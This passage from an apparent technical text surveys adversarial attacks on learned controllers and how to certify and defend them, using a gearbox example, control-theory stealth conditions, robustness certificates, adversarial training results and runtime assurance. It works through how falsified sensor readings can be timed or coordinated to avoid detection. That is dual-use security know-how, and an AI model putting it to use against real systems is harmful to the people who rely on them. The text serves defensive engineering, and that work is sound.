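The attack works only if the observer never learns how the runs turned out. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the controller receives no separate reward signal during operation. A record of whether each action had worked would look quite different under attack.

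In a longer run, each observation also has to follow plausibly from the previous ones and from the controller's actions. The perfect attack achieves this by showing the controller a fictional run. When the task is to balance a pole on a cart, the attack shows the controller the mirror image of the real starting position, then shows how that imaginary pole would respond to the controller's commands while the real pole falls.

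### Learned detectors and human observers

The researchers tested their attacks on four simulated tasks. They gave each controller a learned detector of unusual observations, combined with a CUSUM and tuned to raise a false alarm in 3% of runs. For comparison, they also tested SA-MDP, an earlier attack by a learned adversary that does not try to avoid detection. SA-MDP had the same attack budget as the ε-illusory attack, while the perfect attack had a larger one. The table shows the average total reward, with the share of runs that raised an alarm in brackets.

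| Task | No attack | SA-MDP | ε-illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| Hopping robot | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |
| Running robot | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |

The detector caught nearly every SA-MDP attack, but under the perfect attack it raised alarms about as often as it did with no attack. Staying undetectable weakened the adversary only slightly on the pole and pendulum tasks, but much more on the hopping robot, which kept about 70% of its normal reward.

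The 0% alarm rate for the running robot under attack is odd, because ordinary runs caused an alarm 3.1% of the time. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The detector apparently scored the attacked runs as more ordinary than the ordinary runs. The lack of alarms is also a statistical trace, and an observer could have found it by tracking the alarm rate over many runs.

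Ten graduate students then watched short clips of the pole and the pendulum and marked those that seemed to show a different system from the one in an introductory video. They marked 81% of the clips with SA-MDP attacks, 32% of those with ε-illusory attacks and 34% of those without any attack. The study is too small to show that people can't detect ε-illusory attacks, and the students were not very good detectors, since they marked about a third of the normal clips. The clips also presumably showed what the controller observed, so someone watching the real pole would have seen it fall.

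### The gearbox: ordinary errors at the wrong moment

An adversary can apply the idea of the two-state example to the gearbox, whose policy shifts up when the engine-speed reading reaches 5,750 RPM. Suppose that 4% of a trip's readings fall near this shift point. The tachometer's ordinary errors are equally likely to be anywhere from −5% to +5%, so the lowest 4% of them lie between −5% and −4.6%. The adversary uses these errors near the shift point and all the others elsewhere:

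| Engine speed | Share of readings | Errors supplied | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the shift point | 4% | −5% to −4.6% | −4.8% |
| Everywhere else | 96% | −4.6% to +5% | +0.2% |
| Whole trip | 100% | −5% to +5% | 0% |

Over the whole trip, the errors have exactly their usual distribution, and each one satisfies assumption AP3. But when the true speed is 6,000 RPM, the reading is at most 5,724, so the policy doesn't shift, and the engine exceeds its limit on every upshift.

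A test that groups the errors by engine speed finds this attack, because errors near the shift point should average zero. Comparing the tachometer with the wheel sensor over twelve of those readings would catch it about 93% of the time on a single upshift, at the earlier threshold of three standard deviations. A CUSUM would also react, since the low errors come one after another. The attack leaves no trace only if the observer sees neither the order of the errors nor the engine speed at which each occurred. The theoretical limit applies only if P₀ and P₁ match for the complete record.

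An adversary who can also falsify the wheel sensor comes much closer to this. Suppose both sensors report 90% of their normal readings. They still agree with each other as well as before at every engine speed, and their readings fit a car going 10% slower. At 6,000 RPM the tachometer shows 5,670 at most, so the engine again passes its limit. The 10% error violates AP3, but neither sensor can reveal it any more. Detecting it would take a measurement that the adversary hasn't falsified, such as the speed from a satellite receiver, or perhaps a driver who notices how loud the engine is.

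### Undetectable attacks in control theory

Control theorists have worked out when an adversary can make false readings look like those of a different but normal run. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, study systems that obey linear equations. In the simplest form these are

dx/dt = Ax + Bu,

y = Cx + Du,

where x is the list of quantities that describe the system's state, y the list of measurements and u the adversary's signals. The matrix B determines how these signals change the system itself, and D how they change the measurements.

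An attack is undetectable if the measurements are the same as those the system could have produced without an attack from some starting state. Because the equations are linear, the normal run can be subtracted from the attacked one. What remains is a difference between the real state and the apparent one that has no effect on the measurements. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that such an attack exists exactly when there are a number s (which may be complex), a non-zero list x and a list g with

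(sI − A)x = Bg and Cx + Dg = 0,

where I is the identity matrix. The hidden difference then changes over time in proportion to e^(st).

Suppose, for example, that drag slows a coasting car according to dv/dt = −kv and the adversary can falsify only the speed reading. The conditions hold with s = −k, x = 1 and g = −1, so the adversary can make the car seem slower than it is, provided that the false part of the reading decays at the same rate k as the car's speed. The readings then match those of a car that started out slower.

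This attack has two limits. A monitor that had the car's speed from before the attack would detect a sudden drop in the reading when the attack began. The hidden difference also fades, because a coasting car slows down whatever its speed. In an unstable system, such as a pole balanced on a cart, a hidden difference can grow instead.

An adversary who can influence both the system and its measurements doesn't need the sudden drop, because false readings can cancel the measured effect of each change as it happens. Pasqualetti and colleagues show in a simulated water network that an attacker doing both could steal water from a reservoir undetected.

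They also prove that adding a secret signal to the commands, like the watermark used against replay attacks, does not affect whether an undetectable attack exists. In a linear system the measurements are the sum of the response to the secret signal and the response to the attack, so an attack whose response is zero stays invisible when the signal is added, and the adversary doesn't need to know the signal. A watermark catches replayed recordings because a replay is not the worst possible attack. The same argument applies to random noise, which can also hide attacks that would be visible in a system without noise.

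These results assume an adversary who knows the equations and the complete state at every moment and has unlimited computing power. They also assume linearity, so they don't apply directly to a gearbox that changes gear abruptly. A defender can also use the condition. If it has no solution for the channels an adversary can reach, every attack through those channels leaves some trace in the measurements, at least when there is no noise. The condition also gives the smallest number of channels an adversary must control to leave no trace, which matters when deciding how many corrupted sensors a system should tolerate.

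The need to stay undetected can also limit the damage an attacker does. *On Attack Detection and Identification for the Cyber-Physical System* (2022) describes systems in which any attack that keeps the monitored signal below the alarm threshold can have only a bounded effect. Other systems allow attacks that are both stealthy and severe, for example when the attacker can excite an unstable motion that doesn't appear in the measurements. The gearbox resembles the bounded case as long as the wheel sensor has not been compromised, because errors well below the CUSUM's bias are too small to over-rev the engine.

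### Detecting a false input and resisting it

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, for classifiers, the difficulty of noticing a false input is closely linked to the difficulty of responding to it correctly. The gearbox's policy works much like a classifier, so the result is relevant to it too.

Tramèr's detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε if it gives the right answer for the true input, and either gives the right answer or rejects for every altered input within ε of it. He shows how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

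1. Run the detector on the input received. If the detector gives an answer, use it.
2. If the detector rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and use the answer for that one.

The search always succeeds when the detector is robust for the true input and the adversary has moved the input by at most ε/2. The true input is within range, and the detector accepts it. Any other input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the true one, so if the detector accepts the answer for that input, the answer must be correct. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. Error-correcting codes have the same property, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

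The result gives engineers a way to check claims about detectors. One detector for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, was supposed to be robust on at least 75% of images at a distance of 2.9. This would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Most of their developers had tested only fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later defeated many of the detectors.

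The proof requires the size of an attack to be a true distance, for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The usual measure of a patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't qualify. The proof also sets no limit on computing time for the search in its second step, which would usually be impractical for a neural network. A good detector therefore remains possible under the theorem, but it would imply an equally robust, very slow classifier. Tramèr considers even that surprising, because the robustness of classifiers seems to be limited more by a lack of data than of computing power. The best results for detectors and classifiers with mathematical guarantees fit his theorem closely. A detector reached 37% at one distance, and a classifier reached 39% at half that distance.

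For the gearbox, a detector that sees only the tachometer can't reliably catch small errors near the shift point, where speeds a few RPM apart call for different actions. If the detector also sees a wheel sensor that the adversary can't falsify, the adversary can no longer move the complete input towards one that calls for a different action.

### Whether real adversaries can do this

An engineer might object that nobody outside a laboratory has the knowledge or access these results assume. Franzmeyer and colleagues' adversary knows the true state, how the system responds to each action, and everything the controller has observed and done. It can also practise against the policy beforehand. Few real attackers have all of this, and one who gets a detail wrong leaves a statistical trace.

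The two-state example shows how much such a mistake helps the observer. Suppose the adversary believes that state A occurs in a third of runs, but it actually occurs in 30%. The same attack now makes the controller see A in 35% of runs, which gives a divergence of about 0.0056 per run. By the bound on error rates, a test with 1% false alarms and 1% missed attacks needs at least 800 runs. The attack would mislead the controller in about 520 of those runs before the observer could be reasonably sure of it, which may be much too late.

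Attackers can also manage without much of this knowledge, or gain some of it by measuring the sensors' ordinary errors on their own car. The divergence only has to be too small for the detector in use to detect, not zero. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports on ten methods for detecting false inputs to classifiers, and many failed even when the attacker knew nothing about the specific defence. A truthful adversary, such as the driver in front, has an even easier task because real events automatically produce consistent readings, so this driver could be detected only through the unusual traffic.

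The objection is stronger when it concerns access. Someone who can alter only the tachometer can't hide a large error, however well they know the car, because the reading will disagree with an unaltered wheel sensor. They have to reach the wheel sensor as well, and a security team can test how hard that is on a real car.

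## Replacing the assumption with a limit on the adversary

A team that can neither rule out an adversary nor rely on detecting one can make a more modest claim, which is that the controller is safe against every adversary within a stated attack budget. AD3 amounts to the condition a = 0, where a stands for the adversary's changes. The replacement is

F(w, a) = 0 for every run w within the operating limits and every a in B,

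where F is 1 if the run ends in failure and B is the budget. A search for attacks can refute this claim but can't establish it. That takes a certificate, a proof that a stated property holds for every attack within the budget. The team then doesn't have to guess which of these attacks an adversary will choose, or notice the attack when it happens.

### The gearbox with a safety margin

Suppose the adversary can make the engine-speed reading up to 5% too low, ordinary sensor error included, and the true speed rises by at most 50 RPM between readings. The policy shifts up when the reading reaches a threshold T, and the shift takes effect before the next reading. The proof that the engine never exceeds 6,000 RPM has two cases:

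1. If the true speed is at most 5,950 RPM, it can't pass 6,000 before the next reading, whatever the policy does now.
2. If the true speed is above 5,950 RPM, the reading is at least 0.95 × 5,950, or about 5,652. The policy therefore shifts up, provided that T is no higher than that.

This covers runs of any length and any sequence of errors within the budget, however well the adversary times them. For an error of up to a fraction b and a rise of Δ between readings, the condition is

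T ≤ (1 − b)(6,000 − Δ).

The old threshold of 5,750 RPM meets this condition only for errors up to about 3.4%. With an adversary budget of 10%, the threshold would have to be lowered to 5,355 RPM.

The drawback is that, with an accurate sensor, the car now shifts up about 100 RPM sooner than before. If the reading is 5% too high, it shifts at a true speed of only 5,383 RPM. The engine speed then drops to 3,364 RPM in third gear, which a sensor reading 5% too low would show as 3,196 RPM. The old policy shifted back down when the reading fell below 3,270 RPM, so the team has to lower that threshold too. Otherwise, an adversary could make the car shift back and forth. The table gives both thresholds for several budgets, assuming readings can be too high or too low by the same percentage.

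| Largest error | Highest safe threshold for shifting up | Highest safe threshold for shifting back down | Lowest true speed at which the car may shift up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,950 RPM | 3,718 RPM | 5,950 RPM |
| 5% | 5,652 RPM | 3,196 RPM | 5,383 RPM |
| 10% | 5,355 RPM | 2,738 RPM | 4,868 RPM |
| 20% | 4,760 RPM | 1,983 RPM | 3,967 RPM |

The Q-learner's table makes the penalty somewhat larger because its 500 RPM bins let it start shifting at 5,500 or 5,000 RPM but not in between. Starting at 5,500 is safe for errors up to about 7.5%, so if the adversary can cause errors of up to 10%, the car has to start shifting at 5,000.

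### False observations as part of the decision problem

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) built a general model of such an adversary in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, in which p(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

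Their state-adversarial version adds, for each state s, a set B(s) of observations that the adversary may show the controller when the true state is s. The controller acts on the false observation, but the environment responds according to the true state. For a gearbox at 6,000 RPM with a 5% budget, B(s) contains every reading from 5,700 to 6,300 RPM.

The value of a fixed policy against the strongest adversary satisfies

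V(s) = min Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ], over all ŝ in B(s).

The minimum represents the adversary's choice of observation ŝ. Zhang and colleagues prove that applying this formula repeatedly converges to the right values from any starting guess. A team that knows the transition probabilities can therefore calculate exactly how badly a small policy could do, without training an attacker.

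Finding the best policy is harder because there may be no optimal policy in the usual sense, meaning one that does at least as well as every other policy from every starting state. Suppose shifting up is right in state X and staying in gear is right in state Y. The right action earns 1, the wrong one earns 0, and the run ends after one decision. The adversary can make either state look like the other.

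| Policy | Worst-case reward in X | Worst-case reward in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the observation | 0 | 0 |
| Always shift up | 1 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No policy earns 1 in both states, so none is best from every starting state. The example also shows why a policy may need to act at random. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one, but here no deterministic policy does as well as the coin toss in both states.

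A team therefore has to decide which starting states matter, for example by maximising the average over likely starts. Choosing actions at random would be a very poor way to protect an engine, and the safety margin makes this unnecessary. Shifting and waiting are both safe between 5,383 and 5,950 RPM, so the adversary can choose the action in that range without causing a violation of R3.

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* describes a narrower model in which B(s) contains only observations that leave the optimal action unchanged. An optimal robust policy then does exist and is the same as the ordinary optimal policy. The paper presents this model as fitting most practical tasks, but it doesn't fit the gearbox near the shift point, where an error of a few RPM can change which action earns the most reward.

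### False commands

An adversary can also attack the command after the policy has chosen it. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two versions of this problem. In the first, the adversary takes over with probability α at each step and picks the action, which resembles an occasional sudden push. A deterministic optimal policy always exists in this case. In the second, the system carries out a mixture of the two actions,

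(1 − α) a + α ā,

where ā is the adversary's action. This resembles a constant force against a robot, and the best policy may have to be random.

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, instead let the adversary add an error δ of at most ε to each action. They change the usual learning update so that it assumes the worst error at the next step:

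Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ E[ min E[ Q(s′, a′ + δ) ] ], over all |δ| ≤ ε.

The inner average is over the actions a′ that the policy might choose. They prove that alternating this update with improvements to the policy converges to the best policy against such an adversary. But the neural-network version only approximates the minimum with gradient steps, so the theorem doesn't apply to the trained network. They also found that improving ordinary performance and improving robustness can require opposing changes to the network's parameters, so they remove the conflicting part of each gradient before updating the policy.

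The gearbox has only three commands, so Tessler and colleagues' first version fits it best. An average reward gives little protection here, because a single false downshift at 5,000 RPM with a gear ratio of 1.6 takes the engine to 8,000 RPM, and no choice of shift threshold prevents this. The limit on altered commands has to stay at zero unless something after the point of attack can block the shift.

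### Ways to prove the claim for a neural network

The gearbox proof is short because the policy compares one number with a threshold. A neural network usually has no single threshold that an analyst can read off, so researchers use the methods below.

| Method | What it can prove | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Propagated bounds | A property of one action | The network's weights |
| Exact verification | A property of one action, or a counterexample | The weights and much more computing |
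| Closed-loop reachability | Safety of a whole run | The weights and a model of the physical system |
| Randomised smoothing | One action or the total reward, with a stated confidence | Many samples with added noise |
| Adversarial or regularised training | Nothing by itself | Attacks or bounds during training |

### Bounds propagated through the network

Bound propagation computes limits on a network's output f such that

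f_low ≤ f(x) ≤ f_high for every input x within the budget.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, does this layer by layer. If a layer computes Wx + c, and each input lies within a radius r of its centre m, then the outputs lie within |W|r of Wm + c, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Many networks then apply the ReLU function, max(0, z), to each output. ReLU never decreases as z increases, so the method can apply it to both ends of the interval.

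Suppose a tiny network reads the engine speed x in thousands of RPM and shifts up when

g = max(0, x − 5.5) − 0.3 max(0, x − 5.8) − 0.1

is positive. It must shift whenever the true speed is between 5,950 and 6,000 RPM. With a 5% budget, x is then between 5.6525 and 6.3. The first ReLU lies between 0.1525 and 0.8 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the lower bound on g is

0.1525 − 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.0975.

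The bound is too loose to prove that the network always shifts correctly in that range, although it does. It combines the lowest value of the first unit with the highest value of the second, and no single reading produces both. Methods such as CROWN track linear relations between inputs and outputs, which usually gives tighter bounds but takes more computation.

Bounds can also guide the choice of action. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes an earlier method, CARRL, which computes a lower bound on each action's value given the uncertainty in the observation, then takes the action with the highest bound. This is cautious at every step, but it doesn't prove that a sequence of such steps is safe.

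The choice of property to prove also matters. Zhang and colleagues measure the share of actions during a run that no attack within the budget can change. A gearbox can't reach 100% on this measure, because every policy that sometimes shifts has a boundary where a small error changes the action. For R3, the team only has to prove that the policy shifts up above 5,950 RPM.

A controller can also perform well under attack without a certificate. One agent that Zhang and colleagues trained to play the video game Pong kept its perfect score of 21 when they attacked it with ten gradient steps per frame, but they could certify none of its actions.

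Interval bounds require little enough computation to use on fairly large networks. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) used them to train networks with up to 5.7 million parameters, which mapped 541 laser distances to one of seven movements for a mobile robot. More recently, in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) use them during training to estimate, from runs a simulated robot has already completed, how it would perform under attack.

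### Exact verification

When a bound is inconclusive, an exact method can continue by splitting the problem into cases. In the small network above, the second ReLU switches on at 5,800 RPM, so the verifier can treat the readings on each side of that point separately. The network is linear within each part, so its lowest value there must be at one end. The lowest value of g overall is 0.0525, at a reading of 5,652.5 RPM. Because this is above zero, it proves that the network shifts whenever it has to. If the lowest value had been negative, the verifier would have returned the reading that causes the failure.

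The number of parts makes this difficult. Each ReLU that could be on or off doubles the number of combinations, so 64 undecided units give up to about 18 billion billion. Propagated bounds can rule out many of these, but Lechner and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Corsi and colleagues' count of unsafe inputs also relied on splitting and faced the same difficulty.

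An ordinary program can exactly verify the gearbox's table of 2,015 states. For each true state within the operating limits, the program lists the table entries that a false reading could lead to and checks that every resulting action is allowed.

### Closed-loop reachability

A proof about one action leaves open what happens next. In closed-loop reachability analysis, "closed loop" means that each action affects the next observation. The analysis follows a set of possible states through time:

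1. Start with every true state in which a run may begin.
2. Add the adversary's budget to get every observation the controller might receive.
3. Use bounds on the network to find every action it might take.
4. Use a model of the physical system to find every state that could follow.
5. Repeat from step 2, and stop with a failure if the set ever includes an unsafe state.

If the set never includes an unsafe state, the controller is safe for as many steps as the analysis covers. If the set of next states lies inside a safe set that the analysis has already covered, the controller is safe for runs of any length. For example, the two cases in the gearbox proof show that a car below 6,000 RPM stays below it after every reading.

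The sets are usually approximations that contain some states the system can't reach. These lead to more extra states at the next step. If each step made the set 10% wider than it should be, it would be about 117 times too wide after 50 steps and would probably include an unsafe state even for a good controller. Splitting the set into smaller pieces helps, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of quantities in the state. Dividing each of three quantities into ten ranges gives 1,000 pieces. The simulated humanoid in Zhang and colleagues' experiments has 376 quantities in its state, which is too many for a full grid.

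Lechner and colleagues describe another approach to proving safety, in which a learner proposes a safety certificate and a verifier checks it. The certificate is usually a function that marks out a region containing all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and the verifier has to show that the system can't leave this region. The verifier doesn't have to follow every step of a run, but it still needs an accurate model of the physical system.

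### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. The controller adds random noise to each observation before acting, so the smoothed policy is

π̃(s) = π(s + Δ), with Δ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

When the controller adds noise, a small change by the adversary is hard to distinguish from that noise, which limits how much the change can affect the outcome.

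Li and colleagues review several certificates based on this idea. Some show that an attack can't change one action, and others give a lower bound on the total reward. In the version by Kumar and colleagues, the adversary has a budget ε for the whole run, measured as the square root of the sum of all its squared changes. The worst such adversary is no stronger than one who spends the entire budget on one number at the first step. If the smoothed policy reaches a target reward with probability p when there is no attack, it still does so under attack with probability at least

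Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. With p = 99%, the guarantee is about 91% when ε equals σ, 63% when ε is twice σ, and 25% when it is three times σ. The team estimates p from sample runs, so the guarantee also depends on how well those runs represent operation. By the rule of three, supporting a p of 99% takes about 300 successful runs without a failure.

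Smoothing works badly for the gearbox. An adversary who lowers all eleven readings between 5,500 and 6,000 RPM by 5% changes each by roughly 290 RPM, for a total of about 290 × √11, or 950 RPM. Even the 91% guarantee would require adding noise with a standard deviation of 950 RPM to every reading, and a car that misread its engine speed by that much could not shift sensibly. Smoothing seems more useful when the policy works despite a lot of noise, or when the adversary can interfere only briefly.

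A bound on the average reward also allows rare disasters. Li and colleagues therefore certify a measure that penalises variable results,

(1/β) ln E[ exp(βX) ], with β < 0,

where X is the total reward. Suppose one policy always earns 90, and another earns 100 in 90% of runs and nothing in the rest. Both average 90. With β = −0.05, the first still scores 90 but the second only about 45. In tests on standard simulated control tasks and a machine-replacement problem, training with some aversion to risk generally gave higher certified bounds, especially for large attack budgets. With too much aversion the policies became overly cautious and the bounds fell again.

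### Training against the adversary

Adversarial training shows a network attacked inputs while it learns. For a set of n examples with inputs xᵢ and correct answers yᵢ, it looks for the network parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) Σ max L(f_θ(xᵢ + μ), yᵢ), over all ‖μ‖ ≤ ε,

where L measures the error and μ is the adversary's change. If training finds the maximum with a few gradient steps, a stronger attack may find something worse, so the result is no proof. If it minimises a propagated upper bound on the error instead, the final bound can serve as a certificate.

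Applying the gradient-step method directly to reinforcement learning can fail badly. Zhang and colleagues trained simulated robots with the PPO algorithm and measured their total reward without an attack and under the strongest of five attacks.

| Training | Hopper, no attack | Hopper, attacked | Humanoid, no attack | Humanoid, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,168 | 734 | 5,271 | 884 |
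| Attacks in half of the training steps | 174 | 42 | 234 | 98 |
| Regularised | 3,523 | 1,403 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

The agents that trained under attack barely learned the task. The regularised agents trained without attacks, but with a penalty for responding differently to similar observations. The penalty comes from a theorem that limits how much value an adversary can take away:

loss ≤ 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max · D.

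Here R_max is the largest possible reward at one step, and D is the largest difference that an allowed false observation can make to the policy's action probabilities.

The bound gives a good reason to use the penalty, but it is rarely useful as a certificate. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of R_max · D is 19,802, while no attack can reduce the total discounted reward by more than 200 times R_max. The bound is therefore informative only if false observations change the action probabilities by less than about 1%. For a deterministic gearbox policy, D is 1 if even one false reading changes an action, which makes the bound uninformative.

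Later work trains the adversary as well. Because the state-adversarial problem may have no optimal policy, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) alternates between improving the policy and improving an attacker. Andam and colleagues avoid training a second learner by giving more weight to recorded runs that an adversary would have made more likely. They report better worst-case performance on simulated robots than earlier methods.

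Testing an agent against only a few attackers can make it look more robust than it is, because the settings that produce the strongest attacker against one agent often produce a weak one against another. Andam and colleagues therefore tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, whereas earlier studies had typically used 30 to 200. The attacks in the table above are probably too weak by this standard. In *On the Tension*, an ordinary Hopper agent scored 756 under one of the strong attacks from Zhang and colleagues' paper but only 79 against a learned adversary.

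### What robustness costs on real robots

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues tested certified training on a wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away. A network turned distances measured by laser into movements. They wanted to prove that the robot would never drive forward when something was less than 20 centimetres ahead, and they defined the obstacle at three levels of strictness. They then ran the robot through seven scenarios, such as a narrow hallway and a path around a table.

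| Training | Accuracy on validation data | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

Only the ordinary network completed every scenario, but an attack could make it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres away. The certified networks were immune to this. At levels 1 and 2, their failures all happened while the robot was driving forward, in situations close to those where the rule forbids it. A network that has to be cautious in one region seems to become too cautious, or inaccurate, just outside it. There were only seven scenarios, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the decline appeared at every level.

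The same robot used a camera to recognise gestures that switched it on and off. Lechner and colleagues trained the gesture-recognition network with gradient attacks, which gives no certificate of robustness. Each pixel had 256 brightness levels. Across seven further scenarios, the robot misread two gestures after ordinary training and two after training against changes of one level per pixel. After training against changes of two levels, which people can't see, it misread 18.

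The 2022 study tested 456 models on three tasks, including simulated driving from camera images, to find out whether newer training methods and larger networks had solved the problem. In the seasons they had trained on, most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 runs without leaving the road. No network trained against large attacks could drive safely. Adversarial training also made driving worse in autumn and at night, which were missing from the training data, so robustness to small pixel changes did not carry over to these new conditions.

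Gesture recognition gave a more hopeful result. A vision transformer with 304 million parameters, trained with an improved method, correctly classified 89.7% of attacked validation images and 88.9% of unattacked new images. The best ordinary network reached 94.1% on the new images but only 0.8% under attack. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy still outweighs the improvements from the new methods by an order of magnitude. That seems fair for all three tasks, though in some applications this much robustness could be worth losing five points of accuracy. The 89.7% was measured against one type of gradient attack, so the true figure may be lower.

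Certified training improved less. Making the laser network 16 times larger raised its accuracy by only a few points, and no certified version reached the 80% that the physical robot needs to work acceptably.

### Why robust policies earn less

*On the Tension* compares ordinary training with training against the strongest adversary on four simulated robots. The last column, calculated from the others, shows what share of runs would have to be under the worst attack before the robust policy earned more on average.

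| Robot | Ordinary policy, no attack | Robust policy, no attack | Ordinary policy, worst attack | Robust policy, worst attack | Break-even share of attacked runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 | 52% |
| Walker | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 | 73% |
| Half-cheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 | 74% |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 | 44% |

Robustness reduced the policies' ordinary reward by between 32% and 72%. Average reward alone would justify using them only if about half of all runs were under attack. In a safety case, though, one fall or collision can outweigh many slow runs. Even so, a manufacturer whose robots walk at half speed will be tempted to assume a weaker adversary.

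The paper attributes the loss to training rather than to robustness itself. In its model, the best robust policy and the best ordinary policy are the same, but the strongest adversary makes many mediocre policies impossible to improve with small changes, so training gets stuck at one of them. A method that varies the adversary's strength during training gave consistently better results than always using the strongest one.

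Some experiments found no loss in ordinary performance. Zhang and colleagues' regularised humanoid earned more reward than the ordinary one even without an attack, and Tessler and colleagues also saw better ordinary performance after training against false actions. The gearbox is different because part of its loss comes from missing information. When a reading of 5,652 RPM could mean a true speed of 5,383 or 5,950, a policy that relies on this reading alone has to shift in both cases, however well it is trained.

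### When the budget is wrong

A certificate for a 5% error covers only errors up to 5%. If an adversary causes a 10% error, the certificate is still correct but no longer applies. With the threshold at 5,652 RPM, readings that are 10% low delay the upshift until the engine reaches between 6,280 and 6,330 RPM.

A small mistake in the budget does less harm here. At 6%, the engine exceeds its limit by at most about 63 RPM. The overshoot is small because the policy has a simple form, not because of the certificate, and a neural network might behave quite differently just outside the range that the team checked. Certifying several budgets and reporting how the worst outcome changes is therefore more useful than reporting a single pass.

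The other numbers in the proof can be wrong too. If the engine gains 80 RPM between readings instead of 50, perhaps because a truthful adversary chose a downhill road, the threshold has to drop to 5,624. If the gain stays at 50 RPM but the adversary can also delay each reading by one step, the threshold has to drop to 5,605. The 5,652 threshold fails in both cases, even though the false part of each reading never exceeds 5%.

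The budget is much harder to describe for images. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that many defences look strong only because the usual attacks make small changes to every pixel. In a driving simulator, an attack that could change each pixel by up to 15 brightness steps out of 255 added visible noise but left the pedestrians in place.

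Their own attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model, a type of neural network that generates realistic images. One version removes the pedestrians from a crossing and keeps the rest of the scene consistent with what the car has seen. Another shows an imaginary journey in which the car has already passed the crossing, like the fictional runs in perfect illusory attacks. Sun and colleagues report that SHIFT breaks all known defences, which can only mean those they tested, and reduces agents' total reward by more than half in various environments. The attack assumes an adversary that knows the policy and its defences, sees the true state at every moment, and can replace each image before the controller receives it.

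The attack shows that a proof for changes of one brightness step per pixel covers only a small part of what someone with access to the camera feed could do, though it doesn't disprove any certificate. A pedestrian might occupy only 200 of the 7,680 pixels in a small image, but removing the pedestrian changes many of those pixels by far more than one step.

The team could widen the budget to allow any change to 200 neighbouring pixels. An empty crossing and one with a hidden pedestrian could then produce the same image. To be safe against such an adversary, a controller that sees only this image would have to stop at every crossing, however it was trained or verified.

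## Keeping the system safe when measurements may be false

Runtime assurance leaves the main controller unverified and verifies only a small system that can take over from it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces the approach with an incident from May 2016, when a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The main controller in the F-16 was a human, but the same design works with a learned policy that is too large or too changeable to certify.

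### The Simplex design

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. At each decision it works as follows:

1. The unverified controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor uses the current measurements and a model of the system to check whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after that action.
3. If it could, the proposed action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback, a simple verified controller, chooses the action instead.
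4. The fallback keeps control until a separate condition allows the unverified controller to return.

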